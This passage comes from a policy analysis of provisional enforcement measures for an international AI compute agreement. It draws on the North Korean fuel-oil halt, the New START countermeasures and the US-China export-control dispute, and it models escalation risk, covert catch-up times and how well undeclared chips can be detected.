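| 21 November | North Korea calls the halt a violation and says the Framework has collapsed | 7 |
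| 12 December | North Korea announces that it will restart its nuclear facilities | 28 |
| 22 December | It begins removing the IAEA's seals and blocking its cameras | 38 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave, on North Korea's orders | 47 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 57 |

The oil was cheap, but it was central to the bargain. The Los Angeles Times (2002) described the deal as a plutonium freeze in exchange for oil and reactors, and the reactors were already years late. Once the oil stopped, North Korea was getting very little for its freeze. The freeze also covered about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. The CIA thought the suspected uranium plant might start producing bomb material around the middle of the decade. By stopping the oil, the United States and its partners put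 pressure on the suspected uranium programme, but they also gave North Korea a reason to restart its known plutonium programme, which was faster. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

KEDO did state how the halt could end. The text reproduced by the Acronym Institute makes further shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions to dismantle completely" the uranium programme, and KEDO wanted the elimination to be visible and verifiable. But a state could meet this condition only if it had such a programme and was willing to admit it. If KEDO had instead demanded that inspectors be allowed to visit named sites, a state without a programme could have complied too.

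Later evidence partly supported the accusation. In February 2007, an American intelligence official told the Senate that his colleagues had been highly confident in 2002 that North Korea was acquiring materials for large-scale enrichment, but now had only medium confidence that the programme still existed. Then, in November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges and told him that construction had begun in 2009. Many analysts thought a plant of that size implied years of earlier work, but the plant does not show how far the programme had got in 2002. On the evidence available in 2002, officials could reasonably suspect an enrichment programme but could not know its scale.

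The oil halt was not the only possible cause of the collapse. North Korea may have wanted to restart Yongbyon anyway. It said it needed the electricity, but this is hard to believe. By a rough estimate, 500,000 tonnes of oil a year would generate an average of about 200 megawatts in power stations, whereas the one reactor North Korea could restart quickly produced about five. That reactor was useful mainly for plutonium. North Korea also had reasons to want a deterrent, since Bush had named it in his "axis of evil" speech that January and was preparing to invade Iraq.

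Washington's commitment was also doubtful. KEDO suspended the reactor project a year later, when the Bush administration saw "no future for the project", according to the Arms Control Association. By contrast, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 22 November, 2002* (2002) records that within days of the halt, South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, urged both sides to compromise.

The halt therefore looks like a trigger, and perhaps a pretext, for a step that North Korea had other reasons to take. It still mattered because it let North Korea blame the United States for breaking the deal first. North Korea's foreign ministry made that argument in the Acronym Institute's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002), calling the halt a "wanton violation" of the Framework.

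### New START: answering an open breach

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and required them to exchange data and notify each other when missiles moved. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, since updated). The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. The next month, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation.

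The United States stopped its half-yearly data exchange in March. From 1 June, it also withheld daily notifications and telemetry (data that missiles transmit during test flights) and refused to host Russian inspectors. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as "proportionate, reversible" and meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

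The provisional measures the United States took against Russia in 2023 caused no visible escalation. The United States kept to the limits on its arsenal and continued to warn Russia of ballistic missile launches, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. It also still planned to publish its own arsenal totals, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia said it would observe the limits and continue its launch warnings too. Later in 2023, Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, but justified this by pointing out that the United States had never ratified it.

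The measures did not bring Russia back either. American officials said after talks that Moscow had "refused to change" its course. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor and no formal agreement on his offer.

The situation stayed calm partly because the United States withheld only information and access that Russia was already withholding. But both governments had other reasons for restraint. Extra warheads cost money, Russia was spending heavily on its war in Ukraine, and each side already had enough weapons to destroy the other. Russia may have halted inspections because of the war, in which case American measures confined to the treaty were unlikely to persuade it to resume them.

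The situation stayed calm, but each side became less able to verify the other's weapons. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, warned that without inspections and notifications each side would become less confident that the other was respecting the warhead limit. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. According to *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes*, a Russian state news agency's summary of the American announcement, the State Department believed that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits in 2022, but said that the lack of inspections was making this harder to judge.

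New START is a poor test of action on partial evidence, because nobody disputed that Russia was turning inspectors away. The law of countermeasures requires an actual breach, so a state that only suspected cheating could halt a promised chip delivery only if the agreement itself allowed it. The state could halt a delivery it had never promised without relying on that law. Even after a breach, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles normally require a state to call on the other side to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate before it acts, and it must stop once the other side complies.

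Negotiators can still use the New START sequence. If an AI agreement treated refusing an inspection as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, a party looking for the 5,000 missing chips could respond to the refusal without having to prove what the site contained.

### The subsidiaries rule and China's rare earths

BIS, the American export-control agency, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. According to the Federal Register, BIS and its partner departments may list an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens US security or foreign policy. On 29 September 2025, BIS began automatically applying the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, under what is often called the Affiliates Rule.

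The rule replaced evidence about each subsidiary with a presumption based on its ownership. BIS argued that listed firms were setting up new companies to get round the list, and that it could not keep up by naming them one at a time. A subsidiary could ask for an exemption, but the committee in charge adds entries to the list by majority vote and removes or changes them only unanimously. BIS did not apply the presumption to its Unverified List, which covers recipients whose use of American goods it could not check, reasoning that a failed check on a parent company might not apply to its subsidiaries.

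Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises China's commerce ministry, says in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands. He adds that some American firms stopped trading because they could not work out who owned their customers.

On 9 October, China announced new controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking), batteries and other materials. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) explains that exporters would need Chinese approval even for some goods made outside China with trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, including AI-related components. China also copied the 50% ownership test. The next day, the United States threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on all critical software. American shares lost about $2 trillion that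 day, according to the South China Morning Post.

The governments disagreed about whether China was retaliating. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman linked the controls both to the risk of diversion and to the American rule. In its 13 October *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025), the ministry presented the controls as normal regulation but also complained about the rule. Cui calls them reciprocal. DTN (2025) reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were "not proportional retaliation" but economic coercion of every country.

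China's rare-earth controls may have had little to do with the American rule on subsidiaries. By Cui's count, the United States had introduced about 20 restrictions since the two sides met in Madrid in mid-September. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains* suggests that the controls could give President Xi more leverage before his meeting with Trump. China also issued seven detailed announcements ten days after the American rule, with a week-long public holiday in between, so officials had probably prepared much of the text beforehand. The rule may have affected the timing of China's response more than its content.

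The two presidents met on 30 October and agreed a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the mutual suspensions, including a one-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule from 10 November and of China's October controls. The rule had been in force for 42 days. Treasury Secretary Bessent said Washington suspended it "in return for" China's suspension, according to Kharon. Much of China's package had not yet taken effect, because Beijing had set start dates of 8 November and 1 December for important parts of it. The delay gave negotiators several weeks to agree on withdrawing the controls before they stopped many shipments.

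The suspension has been extended, but only by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the same new date for China's controls. In late November, National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* described the American rule as due to take effect on 10 January. The two governments could extend the truce again.

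The governments ended this dispute by trading concessions, not by checking the evidence. BIS gave up the rule for a time because China had something to trade for it, and gave no sign that it had changed its mind about subsidiaries. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes an earlier round in 2025 in which both governments used export controls as bargaining chips and then agreed to ease them in June. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, calls the later truce tentative. Reversible measures made a settlement easier because they gave both sides something to give back. But an AI agreement that worked this way would release any violator with enough leverage, whether or not it had stopped cheating.

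### What differed between the cases

| | Fuel oil halt | New START countermeasures | Subsidiaries rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Intelligence and a disputed admission | Open refusal to admit inspectors | Ownership; none about most individual firms |
| What the target lost | Half of what it received for its freeze | Information and access that it was itself denying | Licence-free access to many American goods for thousands of firms |
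| Stated way out | Dismantle the suspected programme | Resume inspections and data exchange | Request an exemption, firm by firm |
| Strongest reply available | Expel inspectors and make plutonium | Exceed the warhead limits | Restrict rare earths |
| What followed | The deal collapsed within two months | No visible build-up, but no return to compliance | Retaliation in ten days, truce in a month |

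Every measure in the table had some stated way to end it, so stating one is not enough to prevent escalation. An accused party has to be able to use it without admitting guilt, and quickly enough that waiting is better than retaliating. A process in which thousands of Chinese firms each applied separately for a unanimous decision could not have met those conditions.

The responses available to the target probably mattered more. North Korea could protest by restarting Yongbyon, which also gave it plutonium it wanted. Russia would have had to pay for extra warheads it hardly needed. China's response was powerful but reversible, and it led to talks. Provisional measures are therefore most dangerous when the target already wants to do what the agreement forbids and is held back mainly by the agreement, which the measures put at risk.

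The three disputes are a small and skewed sample, since people remember confrontations better than halted shipments that caused none. The disputes also differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish how much each condition contributed.

### Adding escalation to the threshold

The formula used earlier weighs the harm a measure does to an innocent party against the harm it averts if the party is guilty. Escalation adds a cost that can arise in both cases. Let e be the probability that the measure sets off a confrontation that would not otherwise have happened, and E the cost of that confrontation. Acting is then better than doing nothing when

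p > (C + e × E) / (C + r × L)

The next table reuses the invented figures for a shipment halt (C = 1, r = 0.2) and for disabling a cluster (C = 10, r = 0.5), with L = 100. It sets E at 50, half the loss from an unanswered violation.

| Chance of escalation (e) | Threshold for a halt | Threshold for disablement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| 20% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
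| 40% | 100% | 50.0% |

The case for a mild measure is more sensitive to the risk of escalation because the measure averts less harm. If a halt and disablement each had a 10% chance of starting a confrontation, the halt would need stronger evidence. Setting a lower evidence threshold for halts therefore makes sense only if they are less provocative than disablement. One alarm, which gave a 15% probability of a violation, would justify a halt only if the chance of escalation were below about 4.5%.

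These figures compare acting with doing nothing. If the government would otherwise bomb the site, a halt might lower the risk of a confrontation, making e negative. This is the best reply to the fear of escalation, but it applies only if governments would use force on such evidence.

### Chip halts, cloud pauses and disablement

Halting chip deliveries only to the buyer of the 5,000 missing chips leaves its country with nearly everything it joined the agreement to get. Halting all chip deliveries to that country would be closer to the fuel oil case, especially if access to chips was the main benefit it received for accepting limits. In either case, the accused should be able to end the halt without admitting to a secret data centre.

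China could answer a national halt by restricting supplies that chipmakers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and it first banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024 in response to American chip controls. Such restrictions are expensive, but governments can reverse them. Expelling inspectors would be worse, because the other parties would lose sight of all the country's declared chips over a dispute about 5,000 of them. An agreement should therefore state that monitoring continues during any provisional measure, and should let a wronged party reply by other means, such as claiming compensation or holding back goods of equal value. It should also bar the accuser from ending its own cooperation with inspectors, which the United States did under New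 START, because if both sides stopped cooperating, neither would have evidence to end the dispute.

A rule requiring governments to let inspectors stay cannot stop a determined government from expelling them, but it would make expulsion a breach in its own right, like refusing an inspection.

Cloud pauses are easy to keep small, since a provider can suspend one customer and restore its access when the customer explains the suspect jobs. But a country that rents chips abroad and has few foreign customers of its own cannot respond with the same measure, so it is likely to retaliate elsewhere. The American rules of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips test this on a national scale. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rules broke the presidents' understandings, The Straits Times reports, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)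 see the chip curbs as a test of the détente. Allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June mostly asked for exemptions. The difference suggests that the same measure is riskier between rivals, who are also the most likely to suspect each other.

Disabling chips remotely is the measure most open to misunderstanding. If thousands of chips stopped at once, officials in the affected country might not know for hours whether the cause was a treaty measure, a technical fault or the start of a cyberattack. The danger would be greater if some of the chips supported military systems or the power grid. An accuser could reduce the danger by exempting those chips and by sending a message through an agreed channel as the order took effect, naming the site, the reason and the end date. It could also first ask the operator to switch the cluster off under inspection, much as Iran agreed to suspend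 enrichment, and use the remote order only if the operator refused.

The two-of-three licence described earlier would also limit retaliation, because a government whose chips had stopped could not switch off its accuser's chips on its own.

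## Whether provisional measures would stop a violation in time

Even a measure that provokes no retaliation is useless if the violator finishes before it takes effect, or if it leaves the violator's chips running. The case for tiered triggers relies on mild, early steps averting some harm. Under the threshold formula, a step that averts almost none needs much stronger evidence. How much harm these steps avert depends on how long other states can wait before acting and on which chips each measure can affect.

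### How fast a secret programme could catch up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which a leading country and a lagging one stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If the lagging country secretly resumes improving its systems, it will eventually reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond before then.

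In the model, the lagging country's monthly progress is a sum:

progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The last term is diffusion, which is what the country picks up from the leader's more advanced work. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at the start but fades as the gap closes, so the country has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. The lagging country's own research would therefore run twice as fast if it started cheating one year into the pause, and four times as fast after two years, so it could close the same capability gap sooner.

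| When cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Months left for detection if the response takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 | 8.25 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 6.61 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 | 5.10 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 3.74 |

A fixed detection standard fails under these conditions. Suppose the parties to a 24-month pause promise to detect any cheating within a year, which suits the start of the pause. If a country starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the country caught up more than a month before they found out. The parties would need a standard that tightens as the pause goes on, or a shorter pause.

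The 12 months at the start and the lagging country's six-month delay behind the leader are both assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and chose the diffusion rate and the speed of the country's own research to fit them. The later figures follow from these inputs, so reporting them to two decimal places overstates the model's accuracy. The direction of the change is more reliable, because a secret programme with more chips will catch up sooner under almost any plausible inputs.

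Catching up may also matter less than the model implies. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that restarted after a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catch-up time is the right deadline only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

Similar rivals have less time. A lagging country with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. When two countries are exactly level, a cheat is ahead at once, so the question becomes how long it needs to build a decisive lead. If that takes as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, the time available when cheating starts d months into the pause is

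12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches a similar range by considering how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. Finke imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. A violator whose chips are already running would not need that time. Finke also estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months, close to the six-month lead that Gan assumes.

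### What a slow response costs

Gan also works out when two countries would willingly keep such an agreement. Each pays for monitoring and stays in only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than the country gains from cooperating. With illustrative values for those costs and gains, the catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that in month 18.9. Each month a country needs to respond after detecting a violation shortens the agreement by about four months, so it ends in month 14.8 with a one-month delay and in month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

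This supports letting officials act before a formal finding, since the Iranian case took more than four years from disclosure to the first Security Council sanctions. But every detection in Gan's model is correct, so the model cannot show how valuable speed is when acting sooner means acting against more innocent parties.

Deterring a violation also takes much less monitoring than stopping one. In the example, a 32% chance of detecting a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start of the pause. Monitoring at that level would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme, and 68% of any attempts would succeed. Holding the success rate to 10% would require an average detection time of about 5.2 months at the start of the pause and 2.5 months after two years. The two countries would not pay for monitoring that cut the average below 18 months. A government that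 fears the violation itself, the concern behind the MIRI draft, would therefore want far more monitoring than these countries would buy.

In the model, the other country can respond to a violation only by restarting its own AI development, which ends the pause. In the scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would do better to keep waiting, and a country that cheated would have no reason to expect a response. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. A threat to stop the violator's chips while leaving everyone else's pause in place would be easier to believe. Gan does not model such a measure, and its value would depend on whether it reached the right chips.

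### Passing a limit and gaining a capability

A violator can pass a FLOP limit much faster than it can catch up with a leader. An H100-class chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 30% of that rate, 10,000 chips perform 3 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in just under four days. The next table uses the same assumptions for other cluster sizes.

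| Chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| 16 | 6.6 years | 66 years | 660 years |

The drafters' estimates, given earlier, are about three times faster. Under either set of assumptions, 16 chips would take years to reach the limit, while 10,000 could pass it within the five days the draft allows for clarification.

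Passing the limit does not by itself create a dangerous model, because the drafters deliberately set it low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A state that secretly trained another of similar quality would break the agreement but gain little. The right-hand columns of the table show how long a more useful run might take.

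That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have historically fallen about threefold each year. If the trend continued for two years, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25, and the 10,000 chips could train it in 43 days instead of 13 months. The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms partly for this reason. If the restrictions failed, states would have less time to respond even if nobody acquired another chip.

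### Which chips each measure reaches

Each mild measure works differently depending on whether the violation takes place in a declared facility, on rented chips in a cloud provider's data centre, or on undeclared chips.

| Measure | Declared facility | Rented cloud | Undeclared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment halt | Stops expansion; installed chips keep running | Slows the provider's expansion; the customer's job continues | Stops new supply through legal channels; existing chips keep running |
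| Cloud pause | No effect | Stops the job if the provider obeys | No effect |
| Remote disablement | Stops chips fitted for it; inspectors can have the power cut to the rest | Stops fitted chips, perhaps along with other customers' work | Stops only fitted chips that receive the order |

A shipment halt only limits how many chips the suspect will have later. If the suspect's compute were doubling every six months, a 60-day halt would leave it with about a fifth less compute than planned. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, its research would be about 11% slower until the delayed chips arrived.

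A cloud pause is the most precise of the three because the provider knows which account is running the suspicious job. But a customer with accounts at other providers can still use those. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find rules on who may rent chips in only a few. Two would have providers check their customers' identities, and the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten do not test how well these rules work.

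Remote disablement could in principle stop a run anywhere, but few chips are ready for it. Scher and colleagues think chip security needs another two to five years of development before it is good enough for remote monitoring. They hope to retrofit existing chips within one to two years after that, provided that authorities are already tracking them. Retrofitting would therefore miss chips that nobody had found. The lack of such features matters less at a declared facility, where Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting the power reliable even when monitoring leaves doubts about what the chips were doing.

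Provisional measures therefore work best at sites that verifiers already monitor. A state planning a serious violation would have good reason to avoid those sites, and a halt or cloud pause would not stop a training run already under way on undeclared computing capacity.

### How much capacity could be undeclared

There is no public count of chips in secret facilities, and the best available figures come from tracing ownership. Of the 20.2 million advanced chips mentioned earlier, researchers had not traced 4.5 million to an owner, including 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

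The actual largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller, because the untraced chips have many owners, most of whom may have nothing to hide. But 10,000 chips would be only 1% of a million. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. In a separate effort, the research organisation Epoch AI looked only for large data centres and located facilities holding 15% of the world total.

Satellite images can help find the rest, though mainly the large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. That figure is based on one open study, in which a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller sites in its sample. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher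 and colleagues also expect agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

Smaller sites are hard to find partly because there are so many similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly look into every site above 10 megawatts, but they would need a tip to know where to start among those above 0.1 megawatts. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding sites. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to conceal.

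The 10,000-chip cluster in the timing example is thus about the smallest that satellites reliably find, and it passes the draft's limit in four days. A provisional measure is unlikely to prevent that. A 1,000-chip cluster is harder to find, but it needs 39 days to pass the limit and more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. The most worrying case is a hidden cluster of around 100,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 operations in 39 days. The main protection against this case is that a cluster of that size is hard to hide.

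### What mild measures can still do

Supporters of tiered triggers can reply that a shipment halt limits later growth, and in Gan's model it is growth that shortens the time to respond. MIRI similarly argues that a country outside an agreement, if cut off from new chips, will see its useful stock shrink as existing chips break down and become obsolete.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much time a shipment halt would add. Gan finds that halving the growth of the lagging country's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. By the same equation, freezing the country's compute entirely on the day it began to cheat would lengthen it to about 15 months. After two years of pause, the same freeze would lengthen the catch-up time only from 5.7 months to about 6.6, because the country would already own most of the chips it needed. A halt that started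 only after an alarm would add less time. Shipment halts are therefore most useful early in an agreement and do little against a country that has spent years accumulating chips.

Disabling part of a country's chips would not gain much time either. Other states would have to stop about 44% of its research compute to slow its research by a quarter, which would gain 1.5 months by Gan's figures. The model understates the effect of a larger shutdown because it assumes diffusion needs no chips, so in the model a country with every machine switched off would keep improving. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, more than either hardware measure. The leading country could try to achieve some of that by guarding its algorithms better, which requires no accusation or evidence.

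A mild measure can also stop a violation indirectly, by getting inspectors into a site, where they can have the power cut. If the supplier withholds the next delivery to the buyer of the 5,000 missing chips until inspectors have seen the crates, an honest buyer has good reason to let them in. A guilty buyer has to choose between losing supplies and exposing the hidden site.

A halt in chip shipments only works if the suspected country wants the chips. A country with no chip industry of its own would feel a halt quickly. China might not, at least at present, since Beijing has been holding up imports of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. The threat of a halt would be more persuasive to China if an agreement made chip supplies worth having, or if the other parties could withhold something else, such as chipmaking equipment.

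Inspectors also need to know where to go. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public information to work best in combination with inspections of suspect sites, but they warn that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden ones. To detect training spread over many small sites, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on a thorough initial search for chips, on whistleblowers, and on inspections that one party can request on suspicion. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, partly because so many technicians would have to know about it. That argument is weaker for a single site with a small, carefully chosen staff.

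Suppose the suspect refuses to admit inspectors throughout a 60-day halt and keeps 10,000 hidden chips running. At 30% use, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, some 16 times the MIRI draft's limit. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations, the suspect would have completed less than a sixth of them when the halt ended, and the other parties could still take a harsher step. If the suspect has 100,000 chips, or if better algorithms have cut the requirement tenfold, it could finish the model before the halt expires.
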